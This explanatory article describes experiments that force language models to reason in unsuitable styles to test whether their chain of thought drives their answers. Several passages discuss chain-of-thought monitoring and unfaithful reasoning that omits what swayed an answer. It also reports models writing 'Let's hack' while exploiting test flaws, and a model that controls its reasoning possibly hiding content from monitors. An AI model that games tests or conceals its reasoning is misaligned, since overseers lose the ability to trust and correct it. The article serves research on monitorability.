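# Forcing language models to reason in an unsuitable style: a test of whether their written reasoning produces the answer

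## What it means for written reasoning to produce the answer

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude often writes out reasoning before it answers a hard question. Researchers disagree about how far this text produces the answer. One way to find out is to make the model reason in a form that doesn't suit the problem, such as rhyme, emojis or a language it handles poorly, and measure how much of its accuracy remains. This kind of experiment has no settled name in the literature, but *unsuitable-style test* describes it. Most people who have run one were studying something else, and their results are easiest to interpret alongside other tests that cut, reword or damage the reasoning.

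A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. In 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. A *reasoning model* is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. The reward typically depends only on the answer, so the training does not directly check whether the reasoning is accurate or even readable.

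### Computing with and without writing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it turns all the text so far into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the one before. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

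The stack has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, which limits how many steps the model can carry out one after another in a single pass. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier points in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from high in the stack can get back to the bottom only through a written token. Once the model has written an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it, so the model can carry out more steps in sequence than one pass allows. The chain of thought then serves as working memory.

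*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, transformers of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those a shallow logic circuit can solve. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds real power on problems whose steps must come in order. Both results concern what some transformer could do, so they don't establish whether a model trained on human text uses its own writing in this way.

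Early experiments suggested that writing out intermediate steps helped models answer correctly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on school-level word problems in which a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 20.6% right when it wrote intermediate steps and 5.2% after being trained to answer without them.

A model can also do a good deal of reasoning inside its layers without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary of the work, describes one internal representation of Dallas being in Texas and a separate one of Austin being the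 capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas representation for a California one, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had reasoned in two steps, using the first to get the second, without writing either down.

### Three questions about the text

A model can compute both in its written reasoning and in internal steps it doesn't write down, so sensible-looking reasoning above a correct answer is only weak evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. Three separate things could be at issue.

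The first question is whether the answer depends on the text at all. Asked for 7 + 5, a model may write that 7 and 3 make 10 and that 2 more make 12. The answer would almost certainly still be 12 if those lines were deleted, because the model can do so small a sum in a single forward pass. Written reasoning is *decorative* if the answer does not depend on it, as when a model justifies an answer it has already settled on. It is *load-bearing* if the model uses it to reach the answer, so that damaging it in the right way changes the answer.

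A model may need to write something before it answers without using the content of what it writes. For example, a model multiplying 47 × 86 might write that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then answer 4,042. If a researcher changes the 282 to 292 and the model then answers 4,052, it was adding the written figures. If the researcher instead replaces all the working with a row of dots and the model still answers 4,042, but it fails when it has to answer immediately, then it needed the extra tokens but not the words. Even a dot can help because every extra token gives the layers another position at which to compute. Dots help less than real steps because, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains, they allow more computation in parallel, whereas a chain of thought allows more computation in sequence.

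Researchers disagree about whether the meaning of the written reasoning matters. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought are something like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. In his view, the text makes a good answer more likely to come next, and its meaning may be incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, in the same article, holds that his company's model reasons as a human would. Both accept that the extra text comes with better answers, so the improvement does not show which view is right.

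*Faithfulness* is how accurately the written reasoning describes the process that produced the answer. It is a stronger property than being load-bearing. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, its explanation described the standard method of carrying the 1. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were correct, but the explanation did not match the model's internal computation. The researchers also found a faithful case, in which Claude's written steps for a problem requiring the square root of 0.64 matched an internal representation of the square root of 64.

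Few experiments can look inside a model like this, so researchers mostly infer unfaithfulness from behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes argued plausibly for Yes to both or No to both, citing different facts or applying a different standard each time. On a strict criterion, this happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models are already biased towards Yes or No and then write a justification for that answer. They grant that the change of wording might instead alter which facts the model recalls, in which case the written reasoning could still produce the answer, but from poorly recalled facts. They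 consider consistent behaviour necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Load-bearing reasoning that leaves something out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when made to answer immediately, so the reasoning could not have been a justification of an answer already settled.

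Next they removed one entry from the patient's record and counted how often the diagnosis was still correct. Let *p₁* be the share of answers that were correct with the entry present and *p₀* the share with it removed. The entry then influenced at least a fraction (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* of the correct answers. If the model is right 50% of the time with the entry and 40% without it, the entry influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) at least 24%. A second language model read the chains of thought and marked the entries that the reasoning actively used, but it almost never marked either of these.

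To test whether the influence came in only after the reasoning was written, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without the entry, put the entry back into the question while holding the chain fixed, and recorded the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence seems to have worked by changing the reasoning that the model wrote, even though that reasoning did not mention it. The method measures rates over many runs, so it cannot identify which individual answers the entry swayed, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The result is still enough for a counterexample, because damage to these chains of thought would change the answers, yet a person who read them would miss part of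 the cause.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that omit important parts of a decision without giving an incorrect cause for it.

### Using the text and needing it

Written steps are *necessary* for an answer if the model cannot reach it without them. They are *sufficient* if anyone who continued from the text alone would reach the same answer. Steps can have one property without the other. The lines 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282 are sufficient to find that 47 × 86 = 4,042, but a strong model may not need them. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in the final forward pass. The written conversion would be necessary but not sufficient for the diagnosis.

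A model may also use its steps without needing them, and this case causes the most trouble in experiments. Suppose a model answers 47 × 86 correctly when it has to reply immediately. When it can write first, it works out the partial products and adds them, so if someone changes 282 to 292, it answers 4,052 instead of 4,042. The model's *no-reasoning baseline*, its accuracy when it must answer immediately, therefore shows whether it needs to write, but not whether it relies on what it has written.

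In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment with hints on 11 models. He concluded that whether written reasoning is necessary depends on the model as well as the task, and cannot be inferred from the task's difficulty alone. He also found that models write out reasoning when they don't need to. He thinks this habit probably comes from the later stages of training and could disappear.

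The range of problems that models can solve without written reasoning is growing fast. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on maths problems that models solved with no written working. According to an account on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and developers are always trying to improve that prediction. An experiment that found written reasoning necessary for some problems in 2023 may therefore give a different result on the same problems today.

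### Why people who check on models care

Developers now read chains of thought, mostly with the help of other models, to see whether a system is planning something it should not. Models that exploit flaws in their tests, for example, have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for this practice. They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. On hard enough tasks a model has to put some of its reasoning into words, and on easier ones it tends to do so anyway. They put more trust in the first reason, because training or a model's awareness of being watched could override a tendency. But even when a model has to write down some of its reasoning, they add, the incriminating part might not be included.

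The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, monitoring does not require faithful reasoning, as long as a reader can identify the facts that matter about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. But a harmless written justification could still mislead that reader if the written reasoning did not produce the model's decision. Readers may also have less reasoning to check. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not deliberate.

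The research that Korbak and colleagues asked for included measures of whether the chain of thought has any causal effect on the answer. Researchers test this in several ways. In *early answering*, or truncation, they cut off the chain of thought at some point and make the model give its final answer there. In a paraphrase test, they reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. In a corruption test, they insert a mistake and see whether it carries through. They can also remove the reasoning altogether and compare the result with the model's usual accuracy, or replace the reasoning with *filler tokens*, text with no bearing on the problem. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used strings of dots. In the unsuitable-style test, the model still writes its own reasoning but has to follow a form that gets in the way. This should lower its accuracy if its answer depends on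 the steps that the form obstructs.

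## How the unsuitable-style test works and what its results could mean

An unsuitable-style test compares a model's accuracy on the same problems under three conditions. The model answers without written reasoning (the no-reasoning baseline), with reasoning in any form (the *free-reasoning baseline*), and with reasoning in the imposed style. The gap between the two baselines is the benefit of written reasoning on those problems, and the third score shows how much of that benefit remains when the model has to use an unsuitable style.

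### Running the test

The test requires problems on which written reasoning helps, and difficult problems don't always meet this requirement. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long rows of identical symbols. They compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in how far a model could count was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. With no typical gain from reasoning, this task could not show whether an unsuitable style removes that gain. Problems with short answers that a program can mark are also useful, but the style can spill over into the answer, and a program checking for "4,042" may reject the same number written in emojis.

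The prompt for the free-reasoning baseline should differ from the styled prompt only in leaving out the style rule. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of problems for measuring whether reasoning models obey instructions about their reasoning. Its basic prompt told the model to think step by step and put only its final answer between two tags. The styled prompt added a sentence telling the model to follow a formatting rule in its reasoning, such as using only capital letters or no commas. For the no-reasoning baseline, researchers either switch off the model's reasoning or tell it to answer immediately, then check that it wrote nothing before its answer.

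Most researchers impose the style by instruction. With an open model, they can also guarantee compliance by blocking every token that would break the style's rules. But this may push the model into text unlike anything it would write by itself, which could separately harm its performance.

If the style comes from an instruction, someone has to check *compliance*, which is whether the reasoning takes the form the model was told to use. A short program can check for capitals or commas, though even simple checks go wrong. In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) banned filler words such as "very" and "rather", then inspected 29 of the violations a program had flagged and found that only 8 were real. Most of the false alarms came from "rather than", where "rather" isn't filler. Rhyme and logic are harder to check by program,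 so researchers usually ask a second language model to judge them. The judge has to check more than the wording, because models sometimes echo the vocabulary of the requested kind of inference while reasoning in another way, as Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) observed in *Compliance versus Sensibility*.

### What a style can disturb

Some styles change only the surface of the text. A model that reasons in capitals or without commas can still write every step it otherwise would, although capitals may split words into less familiar tokens. Rhyme interferes more because the model has to plan how its lines end, but it can still use nearly all of the language.

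Vocabulary restrictions remove particular words. Jehu-Appiah banned all forms of "to be" in one condition and of "to have" in another. A model can work around either ban, but "a whale is a mammal" needs more rewriting than "a very large whale". Changing the language replaces all the words at once. Any language can express the steps of a maths problem, so the damage depends on how well the model handles the new one. A data format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange information in labelled fields, keeps the words but forces the model to choose a structure early, perhaps before it has worked out what form the solution will take.

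Forcing a model to use the wrong kind of inference interferes with the reasoning steps themselves. Deduction applies general rules to reach a conclusion that must be true, induction infers a general rule from examples, and abduction infers the most likely explanation for an observation. Tan and colleagues told models to use one of these on problems that called for another. They recorded separately whether the reasoning matched the instruction and whether it suited the problem. This matters because a model that disobeys the instruction may be reasoning well.

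Finally, some styles limit how much content the text can hold. Dai and Fan point out that written reasoning can store only values that the model can name and find again later. Reasoning in numbers alone can hold the partial products of 47 × 86, but it can't easily record which of three suspects lied unless the model invents a code for their names. Researchers therefore have to judge a style against the steps that each problem requires.

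### Two premises that don't hold

The simplest argument from an unsuitable-style test rests on two premises, neither of which is true as it stands. The first is that an unsuitable style lowers accuracy if the model uses its written reasoning to produce the answer. The second is that the style makes no difference to accuracy if the model doesn't use that reasoning. If both were true, a fall in accuracy would show that the model used its written reasoning, and no fall would show that it didn't.

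Load-bearing reasoning can survive an unfit style if the style still carries the content. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86 in verse and writes:

*Eighty forty-sevens: three-seven-six-oh, it's true;*
*six more of them will give you two-eight-two.*

Rhyme is an awkward way to do arithmetic, but both partial products are there, and the model can add them to get 4,042. If it does, the written reasoning produces the answer, and the rhyme hasn't impaired it. Requiring emojis also hardly obstructs arithmetic if the rule allows the emojis for the digits 0 to 9.

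The premise is more plausible if it covers only styles that prevent the model from writing steps it needs. Researchers then have to show that a given style prevents this. They could give the styled text, without the original question, to another model and ask it to finish the calculation. If it succeeds, the text still contains enough information to determine the answer. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the first model may have used a code that the second can't read.

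Even when the style does strip out the content, accuracy could also hold steady because extra tokens can sometimes help a model whatever they contain, as with the row of dots in the earlier multiplication example. A model reasoning in emojis might then beat its no-reasoning baseline even though the emojis carry no information about the problem.

The premise about decorative text fails because keeping to a style can itself be demanding. A model may be able to multiply 47 by 86 without writing out the steps, but make a mistake if it also has to find rhymes. The accuracy lost this way is the *style cost*. It can arise whether or not the model uses its written reasoning, so a fall in accuracy doesn't establish that the written reasoning produced the answer.

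### Evidence for a style cost

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, looked for this kind of drop in accuracy with rules that should not have caused one. They took problems that a model had already solved and described five features of each correct answer: its length, some of its wording, tone, method and structure. They then gave the model the same problems with those features as explicit requirements. The model could have met all five by repeating its earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7% of the maths problems again, but only 85.0% of the questions that required it to combine several facts. When the only requirement was about tone, the smaller models in the study solved an average of 89.6% of the maths problems again.

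Some of this loss would have happened without any rules, since a model that solves a problem once may fail when the wording changes. To check this, Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems to match the length of the versions with rules. Six models then solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them again, compared with between 86.5% and 91.3% when the rules were present. The loss from rewording was smaller than the loss with the rules, but it was about half as large in four of the six models and about 70% as large in another, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The difference between the two losses, roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, is a better estimate of how much the rules themselves reduced these models' performance in maths.

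Even that figure counts some correct solutions as failures because the model left out a unit or broke a requirement about the form of the answer. Models that reason at length were especially prone to this. The rules also applied to the whole response, so a rule that covers only the chain of thought could affect accuracy differently. Still, the study shows that models can follow a style rule well and solve fewer problems. When Qi and colleagues required between 1 and 16 keywords, models met the requirement more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

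Following a style is like doing a second task. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five fairly small open models a second task alongside each problem. Counting a keyword lowered their average accuracy on maths word problems from 88.3% to 82.2%, while remembering a sequence of three words made no difference. Both tasks lowered accuracy on analogies, which the models were much worse at to begin with. How much a style lowers accuracy therefore probably depends on what the model must do to maintain it and on the problem it is solving. Rhyming may be more like counting than remembering, since the model has to keep track of its lines as it writes.

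A second task also adds text, which can distract a model even if the model can ignore it. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by including the same arithmetic expressions in two conditions and asking the model to solve them in only one. Several models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar to interpret sentences when they also had to solve the expressions, a difference that the added text can't explain.

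Dai and Fan found weaker evidence in newer models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash do a second task while counting symbols, and compared this with text of similar length that required little work. While following a chain of references from one entry to the next, Claude Sonnet 5 could reliably count only 67% as many symbols as normal. Gemini's largest drop was to 81%, but the matched text alone lowered it to 91%, and the data couldn't reliably separate the two. In a single run, another task seemed to lower the models' counts by 36% and 28%, but over five runs it had no effect beyond that of the matched text. If an unsuitable style seems to lower performance in a single run, that effect could also disappear over more runs.

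### Retained gain

*Retained gain* is the share of the accuracy gained by free reasoning that survives when the style is imposed:

**retained gain = (styled − none) / (free − none)**

Here "none" is the no-reasoning baseline, "free" is the free-reasoning baseline, and "styled" is accuracy in the imposed style. A value of 0% means styled reasoning is no better than answering immediately, and 100% means it is as good as free reasoning. Dividing by the gap between the baselines makes it easier to compare models that benefit from reasoning by different amounts. The following examples use invented numbers.

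**(a) The gap is large.** A model gets 40% of problems right with no reasoning, 90% with free reasoning and 75% when it reasons in rhyme. Its retained gain is (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 70%.

Retained gain measures how much of the accuracy gain from reasoning remains when the model reasons in rhyme, so a 30% loss doesn't show that only 30% of the reasoning contributed to the answers. The model may have lost 15 points because it couldn't put some steps into rhyme, because rhyming made the task harder, or because it wrote less. It may have kept the other 35 because the verse contained useful steps or simply because it produced extra tokens. The figure is also an average over problems, so rhyme might lower accuracy slightly on all of them, or it might make the model fail every problem that needs algebra and have no effect on the others.

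**(b) A small gap.** On an easier set, the model gets 85% right with no reasoning, 90% with free reasoning and 84% with rhymed reasoning. Its retained gain is (84 − 85) / (90 − 85) = −20%.

Losing all the benefit of reasoning would lower accuracy only to 85%. If the drop below that is real, the styled writing did some additional harm, and the simplest explanation is that having to write in that style made the model worse at the task. The model might also have made a mistake while composing its verse and then relied on it, in which case the answer did depend on the written reasoning, but that reasoning was wrong.

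However, the drop may not be real, because the ratio is unstable when the baselines are close together. Each point of styled accuracy changes the retained gain by 20 percentage points here, compared with 2 in example (a). A styled score of 86% instead of 84% would change the retained gain from −20% to +20%, and on a few hundred problems chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Errors in the baselines make the ratio even less stable. For sets like this one, it is better to report the three accuracies with their margins of error than to rely on the ratio.

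**(c) Poor compliance.** A model again gets 40% right with no reasoning and 90% with free reasoning. When told to reason only in emojis, it gets 85%, so its retained gain appears to be (85 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 90%. But only 20% of its chains of thought comply. In the other 80%, it reasons in ordinary words and scores 90%. The compliant runs must have scored 65%, because 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 90 = 85. Their retained gain is (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 50%.

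The corrected figure assumes that compliance is unrelated to difficulty, but the two may be connected. Kwon and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested tended to comply less on harder sets of problems. Suppose the model complied on easier problems, 60% of which it could solve with no reasoning, and its free-reasoning score on them was still 90%. The retained gain on those problems would be (65 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 17%. The same styled test can thus give 90%, 50% or 17%, depending on which runs and baselines are used in the calculation.

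Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring both baselines on only the problems where the model complied. They can also report accuracy for all runs alongside accuracy for compliant runs. Including all runs avoids favoring easy problems, but it also counts runs in which the model ignored the style. Jehu-Appiah reported accuracy at three levels of compliance and found that the choice of level changed the results by less than one point, even though harder problems produced more violations. Compliance in that experiment was mostly high, so there were few runs to exclude. In example (c), four runs in five break the rule, so the choice of which runs to include matters far more.

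### Controls that narrow the explanations

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in finding out whether people need inner speech for a task. They test this by asking volunteers to do the task while repeating words or syllables. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (Perry and Lupyan, 2013) describes an experiment in which a verbal task disrupted adults' ability to reason about another person's false belief, but a non-verbal task did not. This seemed to show that such reasoning needs language. When other researchers matched the two tasks more closely in difficulty, both disrupted the reasoning to a similar degree.

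De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, reviewed 147 studies that used this kind of interference. They conclude that comparing it with no second task is usually not enough, and that the comparison task should be about as demanding as the verbal one. Comparing styled reasoning only with free reasoning has the same weakness. At least four other comparisons would help.

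As a control, the model can reason under a harmless rule that is about as hard to follow as the unsuitable style but doesn't interfere with the necessary steps. If rhyme lowers accuracy by 15 points and the harmless rule lowers it by 14, the difficulty of following a style could explain nearly all of the drop. If the harmless rule lowers accuracy by only 3 points, a better explanation for most of the drop is that rhyme obstructs useful steps.

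It is hard to find a control rule that is harmless but as awkward to follow as the unsuitable style. Jehu-Appiah used a ban on filler words as a control for bans on "to be" and "to have", since words like "very" play no part in logical inference. The filler ban tested whether a model's accuracy could change because it had to monitor its own output, rather than because it lost those verbs. A separate condition, with a more detailed prompt and no banned words, tested whether longer instructions alone could change accuracy. Jehu-Appiah expected the filler ban to make little difference, but average accuracy rose from 83.0% with no rule to 89.0% with the ban. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of a supposedly harmless rule before they subtract it from the effect of another rule.

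**Styled text on an irrelevant subject.** The model writes a rhyme about the sea, then answers the maths problem. Suppose that in example (a) it scores 45% after the sea rhyme and 75% after reasoning in rhyme. Both texts rhyme and supply extra tokens, so the 30-point difference suggests that the mathematical content of the verse helped. If the model scored 75% after both, that content would seem to have contributed little. But writing about the sea may distract the model more than writing about the problem does, which would make the mathematical content look more useful than it was.

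**Matched length.** An imposed style often changes how much a model writes. In Jehu-Appiah's experiment, responses under the vocabulary bans were generally shorter than those with no rule. If rhyme cuts the reasoning from 400 tokens to 150, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the shorter reasoning. Researchers can compare the rhyme with free reasoning under a 150-token limit, although the limit is also a rule the model has to follow. They should count tokens, not words, because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another. The prompts should also match in length, as they did in Qi and colleagues' rewording control.

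If a style does damage by obstructing useful reasoning steps, it should do more damage on problems for which the model needs those steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that dependence on the text increased with difficulty. Gemma-2-9B followed the same kinds of planted error to a wrong answer about 22% of the time on exam questions that mostly test knowledge, and 41% of the time on a harder set of reasoning tasks. Equal damage on easy and hard problems would look more like a general impairment than an obstruction of useful steps.

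This comparison works best alongside a harmless restriction, because the awkwardness of a style may also lower scores more on harder problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rhyme and the harmless rule each lower a model's score by 4 points on problems it can solve without reasoning. The two styles are then about equally awkward on those problems. If rhyme lowers the score by 15 points on harder problems and the harmless rule lowers it by 6, the 9-point difference is fairly good evidence that rhyme obstructed steps the model was using. Those 9 points would still overestimate the obstruction if rhyme became more demanding than the harmless rule as the problems got harder.

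### Possible results

The table applies only if each difference is too large to be due to chance. "None" and "free" are the two baselines, and the last column gives a comparison that could help tell the explanations apart.

| Result | Explanations left standing | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Styled is close to free and well above none, with high compliance | The style still carries the useful steps, or the model benefits from extra tokens whatever they mean | Styled text on an irrelevant subject |
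| Styled is close to free and well above none, with low compliance | The model mostly reasoned in its usual way, so the score reveals little about the style | Compliant runs, with both baselines measured on the same problems |
| Styled is between none and free | The style obstructs useful steps, has a cost of its own, shortens the reasoning, or does some of each | A harmless restriction, and free reasoning of matched length |
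| Styled is close to none, and free is much higher | The style blocks most of the useful steps, or its cost cancels out the benefit of reasoning | A harmless restriction on the same problems |
| Styled is below none | The style has a cost of its own, or the model relies on mistakes in its styled reasoning | Whether the wrong answers follow from mistakes in the text |
| All three scores are about equal | The model doesn't need written reasoning on these problems, though it may still use what it writes, or reasoning doesn't help with this kind of problem | Problems with a larger gap between the baselines, or a planted error |
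| Styled is above free | The style or the wording of its prompt improves the model's reasoning, or the free prompt didn't bring out its best work | A harmless restriction, and a more detailed free-reasoning prompt |

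## Whether models adopt the style they are told to use

Reasoning models mostly ignore instructions about how to reason. A model's *chain-of-thought controllability* is how often it follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. Most people who measure this hope it stays low, because a model that could control its reasoning could leave out what a reader needs to see. Low controllability makes an unsuitable-style test harder to run, because few runs follow the instruction and can be studied.

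### How often models comply

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, introduced CoT-Control, a collection of tests that each give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning. Suppression instructions require the model to leave something out, such as a particular word. Addition instructions require something extra, such as a set sentence at the start and end of the reasoning. Style instructions set the form of the text, such as lower case throughout. Chen and colleagues found that models largely failed to follow such instructions in their reasoning but could readily follow them in their final output, as Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) note in *The First Few Tokens Matter*.

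OpenAI's GPT-5 followed CoT-Control's instructions 2.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, according to a 2026 research note by Nishimura-Gasparian for METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Kwon and colleagues used ReasonIF to compare reasoning with visible replies more directly. They gave six open reasoning models the same 300 questions and rules twice, once with the rule applied to the chain of thought and once with it applied to working shown in the reply. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their chains of thought and 57.3% of the time in their replies. The results varied widely between rules. None of the models ever followed the rules to reason in capitals or in JSON, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

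Models can also satisfy some of these rules by accident. Fourteen of the 52 language instructions in ReasonIF asked for English, which a model might have used anyway. Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought would fall under them without any instruction. If that model always reasoned in English and ignored all the rules, it would still score at least (14 + 0.2 × 53) / 300, or about 8%. Researchers running an unsuitable-style test should therefore check how often a model's reasoning fits the style without instruction. For rhyme or emojis the rate should be close to zero, but short chains of thought may contain no commas even when no rule forbids them.

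### What raises and lowers compliance

Chen and colleagues found that larger models tend to comply more on CoT-Control, and Nishimura-Gasparian found the same among open models on both CoT-Control and ReasonIF. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than all other current models, and that even the weaker Gemini models have more than OpenAI's. If so, compliance probably depends on how a company trains its models as well as on how capable they are.

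Compliance also falls as models reason for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian varied the reasoning effort of two open OpenAI models, a setting that affects how long they reason, and found lower compliance at higher effort. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip, which could explain this pattern if a single slip counts as a failure. It did in one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, where GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in lower case except for one capital letter. If a model has a 99% chance of keeping to a style in each sentence, independently of the others, it will write 10 sentences without a slip 90% of the time, 100 sentences 37% of the time, and 300 sentences 5% of the time.

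A strict checker would reject a chain of thought that rhymes in 95 lines out of 100, even though it may be a good test of rhymed reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues record partial compliance by giving each chain of thought a score between 0 and 1. But a high partial score can also mislead, because the five lines that don't rhyme might contain all the algebra.

The models Kwon and colleagues tested complied less on harder problems, and the length of their reasoning doesn't fully explain why. Across ReasonIF's five question sources, the correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.784 over the six models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Five sources are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it was positive for all six models and stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for reasoning length.

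More recent models are better at following some of these instructions. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the study, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Compliance rates from 2025 may therefore be too low for today's models, at least on problems that need only short reasoning. An imposed style is still likely to lapse on problems that need very long reasoning, which are often the ones where written reasoning should matter most.

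### Reinforcement learning could push compliance either way

Chen and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning lowered controllability. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase it, and that training on model-generated text can too. The two findings could both be right, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards.

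When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that answers correctly gets the full reward even if it ignores a rule about its reasoning. If the usual form of reasoning leads to correct answers more often, training will strengthen that form, and the model may become less likely to follow instructions to change it. But developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for following instructions in its replies. That habit could carry over to the chain of thought, even if nobody rewards it there.

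The choice of instructions could also affect the result. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight instructions. Models that were good at one of the six addition or style tasks tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. The average correlation between those tasks and the two suppression tasks was −0.29, so models that were better at adding or restyling text were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out. With only twelve models, these figures are imprecise. But if training affects these abilities differently, two studies with different mixtures of instructions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

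Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 can't establish why compliance rose, since a developer may change many things between releases. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that OpenAI seemed at least slightly uncertain about the cause. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with different rewards and measure compliance with each kind of instruction throughout training.

### Habit or need

Low compliance has two possible explanations. A model may keep to its usual form of reasoning because it would get the answer wrong in any other, which would be evidence that the written reasoning produces the answer. Or it may be able to change form without any loss, but fail to do so because its training never rewarded following instructions about how to reason. Kwon and colleagues suggest the second explanation, pointing out that developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve models' answers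 while paying little attention to the reasoning itself.

Several failures are hard to explain by the model needing its usual style to reach the answer. Kwon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for 10 + 5 and told it to reason in fewer than five words. It broke the limit, although it surely didn't need a longer chain of thought for that sum. Another rule in ReasonIF requires the model to end its reasoning with a fixed phrase, such as one stating that an AI produced it. GPT-OSS-20B never complied, even though the phrase comes after the working and can't interfere with it. In an example from Nishimura-Gasparian, GPT-OSS-120B was given a simple maths problem and wrote in its reasoning that it should reason in French, but didn't do so.

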